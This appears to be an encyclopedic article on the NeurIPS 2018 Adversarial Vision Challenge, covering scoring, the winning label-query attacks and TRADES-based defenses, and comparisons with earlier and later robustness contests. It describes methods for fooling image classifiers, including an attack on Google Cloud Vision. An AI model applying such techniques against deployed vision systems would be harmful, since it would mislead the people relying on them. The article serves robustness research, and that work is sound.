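# The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge: results, lessons and place among robustness competitions

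## How the challenge measured robustness

The Adversarial Vision Challenge was a 2018 competition on the security of image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. It was part of the competition track of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until that year), a leading machine-learning conference. Some teams submitted classifiers, and others submitted programs that try to fool them. The organizers, from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, ran the two against each other from July 18 to November 1.

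### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it. People often hardly notice the change. For example, a little carefully chosen noise can make a neural network label a dog as a banana. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation and measure its size as the distance between the altered image and the original. The challenge used L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixel values. Much other work uses L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single pixel value.

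Each image in the challenge had 64 by 64 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 12,288 values in total. The organizers scaled every value to lie between 0 and 1 before computing the distance, according to their software notes in Ecosyste.ms' *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*. On that scale, a perturbation of size 1 could change a single color value from its minimum to its maximum, or change every value in the image by about 0.009. The second change is roughly two of the 255 brightness steps on an ordinary screen, which few people would see.

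The size of the smallest perturbation an attacker can find depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel value to make the correct label less likely. Black-box attackers have no access to the model's internals, but some can still send it images and read its outputs. Those who cannot must attack a surrogate model they have trained or borrowed and hope that the results transfer. Transfer is the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another.

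The challenge focused on decision-based attacks, which are black-box attacks that use only the label the model returns for each query, with no confidence score. One example is the Boundary Attack, one of the baselines the organizers supplied. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, which may look nothing like the original photograph, and tries small random steps that lead on average towards the original. It keeps a step if the model still returns a wrong label and discards it otherwise. After enough queries, the image closely resembles the original but the model still misclassifies it.

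### Why the organizers let attacks and models compete

Nobody can check every image in the neighborhood of a photograph, so researchers estimate a model's robustness by attacking it. The smallest perturbation they find is only an upper bound on the smallest one that exists, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), the organizers' chapter on the results, described this as a core problem of the field. It attributed most failed attacks to trivial side effects such as gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples remain nearby. For instance, a model that rounds its outputs has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based attack then has no direction to follow, even though the boundary between "dog" and "banana" is as close as before.

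The organizers borrowed their approach from cryptography, where people trust a cipher after others have tried and failed to break that specific cipher. They designed the contest as a two-player game in which each side could adapt to the other. During a run, an attack could query the model it faced and tailor its perturbation to that model. Between runs, teams could revise their code and resubmit up to five times per track in 24 hours, and each new submission faced the five strongest opponents identified so far.

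The Tübingen organizers had already started a similar test, the Robust Vision Benchmark, in August 2017. It was ongoing and open to anyone who wanted to submit models or attacks, and attacks could use both the models' confidence scores and their gradients. Brendel and colleagues considered that setting informative about robustness but unrealistic as a security scenario, since deployed systems such as autonomous cars do not expose their gradients. In the NIPS 2017 competition, by contrast, attacks could not query the models at all. The 2018 challenge took a middle course by allowing queries but returning only labels.

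The organizers saw a second advantage in withholding gradients. Defenders can easily mask gradients and confidence scores, but this masking does not affect an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. Such an attacker is weaker than one with access to the model's weights. A high score in this contest is therefore evidence of robustness against an attacker with a limited number of label queries, and a stronger attacker might find much smaller perturbations on the same model.

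### Tracks, images and rules

Teams could enter any of three tracks. In the untargeted attack track, a program received a photograph and access to a model, and had to find the smallest perturbation that produced any wrong label. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)* (2018), the targeted attack track differed only in that the model had to return one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder because every successful targeted example is also an untargeted one, so the smallest targeted perturbation for an image can never be smaller than the smallest untargeted one. In the robust model track, teams submitted classifiers and tried to maximize the size of the smallest perturbation that attacks could find.

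The classifiers worked on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes taken from ImageNet, a much larger collection commonly used to test object recognition. Brendel and colleagues judged that full ImageNet required so much computing that it would have prevented teams from taking part. The popular alternative, CIFAR-10, has images so small that even people often struggle to recognize them. The organizers collected new photographs for development and testing. They released 500 to participants and kept the test images secret until the contest was over. The chapter gives inconsistent figures for the secret set. It lists 600 test images, but also 500 unused ones for the final evaluation and 200 different ones for each of two earlier rounds, which would total 900.

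For each photograph, an attack could send a model at most 1,000 images it chose. Changing each of the 12,288 pixel values slightly, one at a time, to see how the model responds would take about twelve times as many queries. Because the attack saw only the model's labels, most of those changes would reveal nothing, since the label would stay the same.

AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018) required models to be deterministic and stateless. A deterministic model always gives the same image the same label. Noise inside a model easily defeats many attacks because the label near the boundary changes from query to query, and the attacker cannot tell whether a step helped. One of the organizers' three baseline models contained noise, but they had frozen it, so the model complied. A stateless model handles each image with no memory of earlier ones. Without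 this rule, a model could have stored the clean photograph when it first appeared and reused its label for every altered copy. In their contest proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) said they would test whether a model's labels depended on past inputs. Both rules made the attacker's job easier than it may be against a commercial service, whose operator can add noise or watch for long runs of near-identical queries.

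Both models and attacks had time limits. A model had 40 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia K80 graphics processor (GPU), which limited how many networks a team could combine into one entry. An attack had 900 seconds for a batch of ten photographs. If it used all 10,000 queries against a model that took the full 40 milliseconds, the queries would take 400 seconds, leaving about 500 for the attack's own work, such as computing gradients on a surrogate model.

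### The two scores

Let S be the set of test images, A₅ the five best attacks and M₅ the five best models. Let d(a, s, m) be the L2 distance between image s and the adversarial example that attack a makes from it for model m. Then the scores in the chapter by Brendel and colleagues are:

ModelScore(m) = median over all s in S of [ the minimum over all a in A₅ of d(a, s, m) ]

AttackScore(a) = median over all s in S and all m in M₅ of d(a, s, m)

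A higher score is better for a model, and a lower score is better for an attack. In the final evaluation, which used 500 images, a model's score was the median of 500 distances, one per image, each the smallest that any of five attacks achieved. An attack's score was the median of its own 2,500 distances. The five attacks used to score the models all came from the untargeted track, although the chapter's notation puts targeted and untargeted attacks into one set. When an attack failed to produce an adversarial example, the organizers entered a worst-case distance, which AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018) gives as the distance from the photograph to a uniformly grey image.

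An invented example shows what the minimum does. Suppose three attacks, A, B and C, each produce an adversarial example for three images against one model, with these perturbation sizes:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Smallest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Image 2 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Image 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

The model's score is the median of the "Smallest" column, 1.5. If the organizers had averaged over attacks instead, the model would have scored 3.5, although an attacker using all three programs could fool it on every image with a perturbation of 2.0 or less. Averaging gives a model credit for resisting some attacks on an image even when another succeeds with a tiny change. The minimum is the right standard for a defense because a real attacker can try several methods and keep whichever works best.

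The challenge scored attacks differently, judging each one on its own. Against this one model, A would score 5.0 and B and C would each score 4.0, so A comes last even though it found the smallest perturbation in the table. The formula favors attacks that do reasonably well on most images and most models. An attack that does extremely well on only a minority of images gains little, even if it would be very useful alongside other attacks.

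The organizers chose the median to keep outliers from dominating. If all three attacks had failed on image 3 and the grey-image distance had been 50, the model's score would still be 1.5, whereas a mean would have risen from 1.5 to 17.5. The median is just as insensitive to very small distances, so a model could have near-zero distances on 40 percent of images and still score as well as a model with no such weak spots. The score can also be read as the perturbation size at which attacks fool the model on half of the images. This connects it to robust accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly under attack within a fixed perturbation size.

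### Images a model gets wrong before any attack

With 200 classes, even a good classifier mislabels some untouched photographs. The published rules do not cover this case. The closest rule counts an input as adversarial if the model returns no classification for it, for example because of an error.

The definitions nevertheless point strongly to a distance of zero. In the untargeted track, an adversarial example is an image that the model classifies wrongly, so a misclassified original photograph already qualifies, and its distance from itself is zero. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), a paper by the team that won the robust model track, also describes the score as the smallest perturbation distance at which a model fails to give correct labels. The organizers' tools, which PyPI's *adversarial vision challenge* describes as giving access to Foolbox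 models and attacks, relied on Foolbox, a library for testing robustness. According to Foolbox's *FAQ*, the library does not run an attack on an image the model already misclassifies, and returns the image unchanged with distance 0. Teams could write attacks without Foolbox's own routines, so an attack may have had to return the photograph unaltered to receive a distance of zero. If at least one of the top five attacks did so, the model's distance for that image was zero.

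If a mislabeled clean image counted as a distance of zero, the contest measured ordinary accuracy along with robustness. A model that mislabeled more than half of the clean images would have a median distance of zero, and so a score of zero, however well it defended the rest. If a model mislabeled 40 percent, its score would be the distance below which only a sixth of its correctly labeled images fell. Defenders therefore could not sacrifice unlimited accuracy to gain robustness.

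### Choosing the top five

The organizers needed the five best attacks to rank the models and the five best models to rank the attacks, so each ranking depended on the other. An attack that works very well on one model and poorly on all others scores better if that model is in the top five. But if the attack then enters the top five itself, the model's score drops, perhaps far enough to push the model out of the top five. The attack would then no longer be scored on the model that had raised its score.

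During the contest, Brendel and colleagues tested every submission against the current top five opponents on 200 validation images, and they kept the top-five lists fixed between major evaluations. They had proposed updating the lists every two weeks, but the contest had only two development rounds before the final one.

The obvious way to redraw the lists is to run every attack against every model on every image, and the organizers calculated what that would cost. With 100 attacks, 100 models, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, the models would have to process two billion queries. At 40 milliseconds each, that takes up to 925 days on a single GPU. The organizers had $65,000 worth of donated cloud computing for the whole contest, so they used elimination rounds:

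1. They closed submissions for 72 hours and ran all models against all attacks on just 10 images, then kept the better half of each list.
2. They ran the survivors against each other on 20 images and halved both lists again.
3. They repeated this until ten models and ten attacks remained, and ran those on all 200 secret images to find the best five of each.
4. They scored all submissions again, on the 200 validation images, against the new top five.

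Halving both lists leaves a quarter of the pairings, so the second round takes half as much computation as the first with twice as many images. In the organizers' example, the procedure needs at most 82 GPU-days. That figure seems to cover only the search for the new top five. By the same arithmetic, the scoring in the last step could take another 93 GPU-days, since each of 100 models must be tested against five attacks, and each of 100 attacks against five models, on 200 images.

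The organizers used the same elimination scheme for the final evaluation, with 500 unused images at the last stage. Brendel and colleagues wrote that the circular dependence did not affect this evaluation because every model was tested against every attack. Under their own protocol, though, that was true only of the opening round, which used 10 images and produced scores they called very rough. A leading entry was unlikely to be eliminated in that round, since it would have had to finish in the bottom half of the field. Strong entries were more at risk in the later cuts, where the remaining entries were closer in strength and a few unlucky images could decide which one placed tenth and which eleventh.

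## What won, and what the organizers concluded

The organizers announced the results on November 9, 2018. The robust model track had 352 participants, the untargeted attack track 96 and the targeted attack track 63. Brendel and colleagues counted well over 3,000 submissions. That is about six per participant, so most were probably revisions of earlier ones.

The organizers invited the three best teams in each track to describe their methods. Five teams took all nine places:

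| Place | Robust model | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU |
| Second | Wilson | csy530216 | ttbrunner |
| Third | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR |

The Petuum-CMU team came from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University. JeromeR was the team of Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann of ÉTS Montreal. Wilson and csy530216 were separate teams from Tsinghua University, and ttbrunner came from fortiss, a research institute in Munich. Petuum-CMU and JeromeR placed in all three tracks, partly because a robust network is also a good surrogate for attacking other robust networks.

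### The winning attacks

JeromeR's untargeted attack combined surrogate models with label queries. For each photograph, it worked as follows:

1. The program ran two gradient-based attacks on each of 11 surrogate networks, which gave 22 perturbations. This cost no queries, since the team had trained the surrogates itself.
2. It kept the direction of each perturbation and discarded the length.
3. Along each direction, it looked for the target model's decision boundary, where the label changes. It started with a very small perturbation and enlarged it exponentially until the target returned a wrong label. A binary search then located the boundary more precisely.
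4. It took the smallest adversarial example from these searches and refined it with the Boundary Attack.

A surrogate can give roughly the right direction toward a wrong label but the wrong distance. The queries in step 3 correct the distance, and few are needed because ten halvings narrow an interval about a thousandfold. If each search took 15 queries, all 22 would use 330 of the 1,000 allowed. The Boundary Attack could use the rest, starting from an image already close to the original.

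One of the two gradient-based attacks, DDN, was the team's own. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) describes how it finds small perturbations quickly. The leading earlier method, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, minimizes a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a term that rewards misclassification. The right weight varies greatly from image to image, so the method must search for it. DDN needs no weight. At each iteration, it takes a step along the gradient and then rescales the perturbation, making it slightly shorter if the current image already fools the model and slightly longer if not. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took less than 10 minutes and the Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours.

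The untargeted attack that placed second, by csy530216, was an evolutionary variant of the Boundary Attack. It drew random noise on a 10 by 10 grid and stretched it over the central 40 by 40 pixels, so it had to search over only 300 numbers instead of 12,288. It also tracked which changes had succeeded and favored similar ones in later steps.

Ttbrunner's targeted attack biased the Boundary Attack's random steps in two ways. It used smooth noise patterns, which the team expected to survive defenses that filter out fine-grained noise, and it tilted each step towards the gradient of a surrogate model. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl et al., 2018) reports a median distance against the top five models of 20.2 without either bias, 15.1 with smooth noise and 9.5 with both.

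Petuum-CMU's attacks used the fewest queries. The program ran three standard gradient-based attacks on a surrogate model, checked which results fooled the target model, and of those that did, submitted the one with the smallest perturbation. The team said this needs only a few queries per image. The approach still won the targeted track, using a surrogate that averaged two networks, and came third in the untargeted track with a single network. JeromeR's method often found no targeted example, and when that happened, the final version returned a training image of the target class.

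AIcrowd's leaderboard for the untargeted track lists five leading scores (1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293) without team names or the evaluation round. A perturbation of 1.6 spread evenly over the image changes each color value by less than four of 255 brightness steps. The field behind the leaders was much weaker. Brunner and colleagues also entered a program that guessed smooth noise patterns at random and shrank the ones that worked. It placed in the top ten with a median distance of 4.28, compared with 11.15 for ordinary random noise.

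### Why adversarially trained surrogates worked better

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. JeromeR found that surrogates trained this way produced better attack directions. In the team's example, which used one image and an adversarially trained target, the direction from an adversarially trained surrogate crossed the target's boundary at a much smaller distance than the direction from a normally trained one.

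*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reports a larger experiment with a similar result. The target was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that classified 85.49% of clean images correctly. Adversarial examples from a normally trained surrogate reduced its accuracy only to 84.39%, while examples from a surrogate trained with Petuum-CMU's method reduced it to 66.00%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the choice of surrogate made almost no difference.

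The likely reason is that normally trained networks rely partly on faint patterns that adversarially trained networks learn to ignore. A normally trained surrogate's gradients point towards changes in those patterns, which have little effect on robust targets like the ones the contest's attackers faced. An adversarially trained surrogate ignores those patterns too, so its gradients point towards changes that still affect the target. However, Petuum-CMU reported that the best surrogates balanced robustness with accuracy on clean images.

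In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had already recommended adversarially trained surrogates for testing ImageNet models. They tested one against ensemble adversarial training, a defense that trains a network on adversarial examples made for other networks. The defended model's reported accuracy against transferred examples had been 66.6%, and their surrogate reduced it to 47.1%. Brendel and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their chapter that ensemble adversarial training defends effectively against transfer attacks. The contest gives reason to doubt this, since Brunner and colleagues learned from other participants that most of the winning models used variants of that defense and most of the winning attacks relied on transfer.

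### TRADES and the other winning defenses

Petuum-CMU trained its defense with a method called TRADES, which treats robustness and ordinary accuracy as separate goals. Its starting point is two error rates. Natural error is the share of clean images that a model misclassifies. Robust error is the share of images that the model misclassifies after some perturbation of size at most ε. The difference between them is the boundary error, the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary:

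robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error is therefore at least as large as natural error. The team's contribution to the organizers' chapter has a misprint that reverses this inequality.

A toy example in the TRADES paper shows how accuracy and robustness can conflict. Points lie on a line divided into segments of length ε, and the correct label alternates from one segment to the next. A classifier that learns this pattern perfectly has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because every point is within ε of a segment with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, but no perturbation can change its answer, so both of its errors are 50%.

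Error rates change in jumps, so training needs a smooth substitute. TRADES minimizes the average over the training images of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the model's output for image x, y is the correct label, and L measures disagreement. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalizes the model if its output changes sharply anywhere near the image, which pushes the decision boundary away from it. Standard adversarial training has one term, the disagreement between the correct label and the model's output on the worst nearby image.

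To find that worst nearby image, the program first adds a little random noise to the original. Without the noise, x′ would start equal to x, where the gradient of the second term is zero, so the search would have no direction to follow. The program then takes several gradient steps that increase the disagreement, staying within ε of the original. Finally, it updates the network's weights to reduce the sum of both terms.

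The number λ sets the balance between robustness and accuracy on clean images, with smaller values putting more weight on robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. The paper proves bounds that justify this kind of loss for two-class problems. It calls the extension to more classes heuristic, so the proofs do not directly cover a contest with 200 classes.

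Petuum-CMU's entry combined three ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, each trained separately with TRADES. It added their logits, the scores for each class before conversion to probabilities, with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. The entry won even though one of the five attacks used to score it was Petuum-CMU's own, which took its gradients from a network trained with the same method.

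According to the TRADES paper, the entry beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance. The contest scored entries by median distance, so 11.41% is not the official winning margin.

The victory also does not show how much TRADES helped, because the entries differed in size and architecture as well as training. The third-placed defense, for instance, was a single network. The paper's CIFAR-10 comparison is better evidence for the method because it used the same architecture for TRADES and standard adversarial training. Under a 20-step white-box attack, robust accuracy was 56.61% with TRADES and 47.04% with standard adversarial training, though clean accuracy was about two percentage points lower with TRADES.

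The Wilson team, in second place, mixed white-box adversarial examples with examples transferred from three other networks. It stopped each transfer attack as soon as the example fooled a model already trained on white-box adversarial examples, so the strength of the perturbation varied with the image. Transferred examples without this early stop did not help. The team also trained networks to match one another's outputs, but this helped only marginally on Tiny ImageNet. Its final entry combined three networks, mainly to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

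JeromeR's third-place defense started from a network already trained on full ImageNet and trained it for nine more passes through Tiny ImageNet, using adversarial examples generated by DDN. Each was the closest example DDN could find, capped at an L2 distance of 2.0, whereas standard adversarial training uses the most damaging example within a fixed distance. JeromeR's choice matched the contest's measure, the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

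### The follow-up test

After the contest, Brendel and colleagues compared the three winning defenses with two of their baseline models, an ordinary ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 trained with Adversarial Logit Pairing, the defense Kannan and colleagues proposed. The organizers ran three groups of attacks on all five models: the five baseline attacks from the first round, the five winning untargeted attacks, and four gradient-based attacks with full white-box access.

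The organizers reported the results as plots. The winning defenses were substantially more robust than the baselines in the contest's black-box setting, but the improvement carried over only "to a small extent" to white-box attacks. The winning attacks came much closer than the baseline attacks to the performance of white-box attacks, but were still weaker.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the baseline models, because the organizers had published their weights. Two of the five baseline attacks took their gradients from the adversarially trained ResNet-50, so they attacked that model with its own gradients. The evolutionary attack, one of the five winning attacks, used the same network to find its starting images. The winning defenses kept their weights private during the contest, which may account for some of their advantage, though it cannot explain the smaller gain they also showed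 under white-box attack.

The chapter also shows the smallest perturbations that the winning attacks found for three photographs. The perturbations are clearly visible on a lighthouse and a bus, though they would not mislead a person, and are hard to see on a parking meter. Brendel and colleagues had written that no attack should be able to find an imperceptible perturbation for a robust network. By that standard, even the best defenses in the contest fell short. The targeted perturbations were much larger and contained recognizable parts of the target class, such as dog faces or pieces of pizza.

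The organizers took the plots as evidence that attacks and defenses had successfully co-evolved. The plots do show that both sides improved on the baselines, but co-evolution also requires teams to adapt to their opponents, and testing finished entries cannot show whether they did. DDN and TRADES are general methods that might have done equally well without the competition rounds. Running each round's entries against those from the other rounds would have tested co-evolution more directly.

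### How strong the baselines were

Brendel and colleagues concluded that the winners had "vastly outperformed" the baselines within the contest's attack scenario, and that some of these baselines had been state of the art. Their own test supports the claim that the winners did much better, but the claim about the state of the art depends heavily on Adversarial Logit Pairing, whose robustness other researchers disputed during the contest.

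The method shows a network an image and an adversarial version of it, and penalizes differences between the two sets of logits. Kannan and colleagues, one of whom also helped organize the contest, tested it on ImageNet against targeted white-box attacks that could change each color value by up to 16 of 255 steps. They reported that their model classified 27.9% of images correctly, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the pairing. Their attacks took at most 10 gradient steps.

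In July 2018, the month the contest opened, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a released ImageNet model trained with this method, using up to 1,000 steps. At the same perturbation limit, targeted attacks reduced its accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The method had made the loss around each image bumpier, so gradient-based attacks needed more steps to find adversarial examples, but it had not removed them. The method's developers acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the public model was not robust, but the original 27.9% remains unverified.

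A second re-evaluation, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), used the contest's dataset, Tiny ImageNet. It tested a ResNet-50 that Kannan and colleagues had released for that dataset. The model was probably the contest's baseline, since the architecture, method and dataset all match. Its accuracy was 72.0% on clean images and 31.8% under a 10-step attack. Accuracy fell to 10.0% when the attack took 400 larger steps, and to 3.6% when it also used 100 random starting points.

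An adversarially trained network had 16.3% accuracy under the strongest attack, so the supposedly advanced baseline was less robust than a simpler method. Adding logit pairing to that network raised its accuracy under attack only to 16.5%. But the simpler network classified only 41.2% of clean images correctly. If the contest counted misclassified clean images as distance zero, a model with that accuracy on the contest's images would have scored zero. The released model was therefore a reasonable baseline for this contest, but a poor measure of how much the winners had improved white-box robustness.

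These tests limited the largest change to any pixel value and used targeted attacks, whereas the contest used L2 distance and mostly untargeted attacks on models, so the tests do not show how the baseline would have scored in the contest. They are still relevant to the organizers' white-box test, because a gradient-based attack with too few steps can make a model look several times more robust than it is. The small white-box gain of the winning defenses is therefore reliable only if the four attacks used to measure it were strong enough.

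### The warning about deployed systems

One of the organizers' two practical conclusions was that better decision-based attacks help researchers evaluate new defenses, because these attacks need no changes to work against a model that masks its gradients. The contest supports this, but its strongest attacks owed much of their strength to surrogate models. A researcher who wants comparable results must first train good surrogates, and a defense that blocks transfer from them could still look stronger than it is.

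The organizers also concluded that operators of deployed systems should not feel safe just because they hide a model's internals or limit queries. This warning against relying on secrecy is sound, because the winning attacks found small perturbations using only labels and at most 1,000 queries per photograph. But the attackers had advantages they might not have against a commercial service. They knew all 200 classes and had the same public training images as the defenders. Both sides also built on the same families of networks, especially ResNets. These advantages made an attacker's surrogate model more likely to resemble its target. The contest's distances are therefore weak evidence of how small a perturbation would fool a service with private training data and unknown categories.

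Brunner and colleagues provide some evidence from outside the contest. They attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, without knowing its full list of classes. After 346 queries, the service labeled a photograph of a person as a bear. After 1,000 queries on another image, it no longer returned any labels that referred to pedestrians. Both perturbations were visible, though the team judged them small enough to fool an unsuspecting viewer. These two images show that such attacks are possible, but they are too few to establish how often the attacks succeed.

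Their larger experiment suggests that query limits offer some protection. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, their best targeted attack succeeded within a set distance on 10% of images after 1,000 queries and on 85% after 15,000. The surrogate, which had no adversarial training, helped little even though it was trained on the same public dataset as the target. A strict limit can therefore make a targeted attack fail on most images, particularly if the attacker lacks a good surrogate, but an attacker may get around it by opening more accounts or waiting longer.

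## How the 2017 competition and Google's challenge differed

The NIPS 2017 competition ran a year before the Adversarial Vision Challenge and shared an organizer with it, Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain. Google announced its Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge on September 13, 2018, while the Adversarial Vision Challenge was still accepting entries. The three contests gave attackers very different powers, so a win in each means something different.

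| | NIPS 2017 | Adversarial Vision Challenge | Google's planned contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | None, not even queries | Up to 1,000 label queries per photograph | Weights, source code and training code |
| Permitted changes | At most 4 to 16 of 255 steps per color value | Any, but a smaller L2 distance scores better | Any image that human judges agree shows a bird or a bicycle |
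| Scoring of defenses | Share of images classified correctly, averaged over all attacks | Median over images of the smallest perturbation from the five best attacks | A single confident mistake breaks the defense |
| Duration | July to October 1, 2017 | July 18 to November 1, 2018 | No end date |
| What a win shows | The defense resists most attacks prepared without access to it | Strong label-only attacks need larger changes than they do on rival models | Nobody found a confident mistake in 90 days of full access |

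The last column describes the contest Google planned, which was to follow a warm-up with fixed attacks.

### NIPS 2017: attacks without queries

Google Brain organized the 2017 competition because researchers usually tested defenses only against attacks they had picked themselves. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) described a contest between independent teams as less conclusive than a mathematical proof of robustness but more realistic than a test by the defense's inventors.

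In the final round, each attack received 5,000 secret photographs in batches of 100. For each batch, the organizers randomly chose how far any color value could change (4, 8, 12 or 16 steps out of 255) and trimmed any change that exceeded the limit. The attack returned one altered version of each photograph without querying any defense. The organizers then ran every defense on the same altered images and scored each by the share it classified correctly, averaged over all targeted and untargeted attacks.

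Attackers therefore had to guess which defenses they faced. The TSAIL team from Tsinghua University, which won all three tracks, based its untargeted attack on eight public networks. It averaged their logits, so that a perturbation had to work against the whole group, and followed a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one. This kept the search from exploiting a flaw found only in those eight networks. The attack fooled defenses on 78.2% of images on average, but fooled the most resistant defense on only 13.6%. TSAIL's targeted examples did not transfer at all in its own tests, so the team attacked several popular networks and relied on defenders having used them. This approach won the targeted track with a success rate of 40.2%.

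TSAIL's winning defense put a second neural network, a denoiser, in front of each classifier to estimate the adversarial noise in an image and subtract it. TSAIL trained the denoiser to make the classifier's internal response to the cleaned image match its response to the original. An ordinary denoiser learns to reproduce the original pixels, but the small errors it leaves can grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. TSAIL used a training set of 20,000 ImageNet photographs altered by simple gradient-based attacks on many models.

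After the competition, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defense's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most:

| Rank | Defense | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organizers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

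The entry ranked 24th had the best worst-case accuracy, more than four times the winner's, but this did not improve its official rank. The published scores imply that 145 attacks counted toward each defense's average, so a single attack could lower it by at most 0.7 percentage points. The attack that made TSAIL's defense misclassify 88% of images lowered its average by only about 0.6 points, although a real attacker who found that attack would use it every time. The average also included many targeted attacks, which were much weaker and rarely lowered a defense's score much.

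These results also weaken the case for ensemble adversarial training as a defense against transfer attacks. In their 2018 contest proposal, Brendel and colleagues wrote that the 2017 competition had shown the method to be effective. But the baseline in the table, a network trained this way, had a worst-case accuracy of 1.9%. Its weights were public, and TSAIL's winning attack used it as one of its surrogates, so some attackers effectively had white-box access. The low figure therefore does not prove that the method fails against attackers who lack the network.

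Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) noted in *CAAD 2018* that white-box attacks later defeated both top defenses. The runner-up, iyswim, classified 30 randomly resized and padded versions of each image and averaged the results.

### What the 2018 rules fixed and what they gave up

The Adversarial Vision Challenge let attacks query each model and adapt to it, and it replaced the average over attacks with the smallest perturbation found for each photograph. This scoring is stricter than even the worst-case figures from 2017, which pick one attack for the whole set of photographs. If one attack fools a model on half of the photographs and another fools it on the other half, the model's worst-case accuracy by the 2017 method is 50%, although an attacker using both could fool it every time. The best 2017 entry's 53.6% may therefore overstate how well it would have resisted all the attacks together.

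The 2018 challenge also dropped the fixed limit on perturbation size and instead measured how large a change was needed to fool each defense. This distinguished between defenses that the 2017 rules would have scored equally, such as one that failed as soon as changes reached 17 steps and one that withstood changes of up to 40.

However, allowing queries meant that the evaluation needed much more computation. In 2017, an attack altered each photograph once, and the organizers reused the result for every defense. In 2018, each attack had to run separately against each model. The organizers therefore had to limit a model's final score to five attacks and 500 photographs, compared with 145 attacks and 5,000 photographs in 2017. An attack that was very effective against one model but mediocre against the rest would probably not have reached the top five. The model's score would then not have reflected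 a weakness that the 2017 worst-case figures would have revealed.

Withholding gradients also left white-box robustness unmeasured until the organizers' follow-up test.

The defenses that won in 2018 differed from the 2017 winners. All three winning teams used adversarial training, and none described using a denoiser or random resizing. The rules partly explain this, because a model had to give the same image the same label every time, which excluded random resizing unless a team froze the randomness. Attackers had also learned from the 2017 winners. In the chapter by Brendel and colleagues, the ttbrunner team attributed its choice of smooth noise to the previous year's winning defenses.

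Compute requirements may also explain the change of winners. Sharma and colleagues described adversarial training on full ImageNet as computationally impractical, and this difficulty pushed defenders in 2017 towards methods that needed less compute. The 2018 challenge used much smaller images and 200 classes. The change of winners is therefore weak evidence that queries alone made denoisers uncompetitive.

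### Google's planned contest

Both of these contests rewarded attackers for small changes to existing photographs. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, argued that real attackers are not limited to such changes. They can rotate a picture, or try one image after another until the model makes a mistake. Resistance to small pixel changes does not protect a model against these methods.

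The paper also estimated that the images within 16 steps of any ImageNet test photograph make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images. This is true but not very informative, because almost all possible images are meaningless noise. The rotation and trial-and-error examples are more convincing.

If an attacker changes a photograph of a dog only slightly, researchers can assume it still shows a dog. When attackers can submit any image, someone has to decide what it shows. Google's team therefore chose a task on which people would rarely disagree, telling birds from bicycles. At least three human judges would examine each submission. They all had to be certain that it contained a bird or a bicycle but not both, and that the object was real, complete, unobstructed and large enough in the frame.

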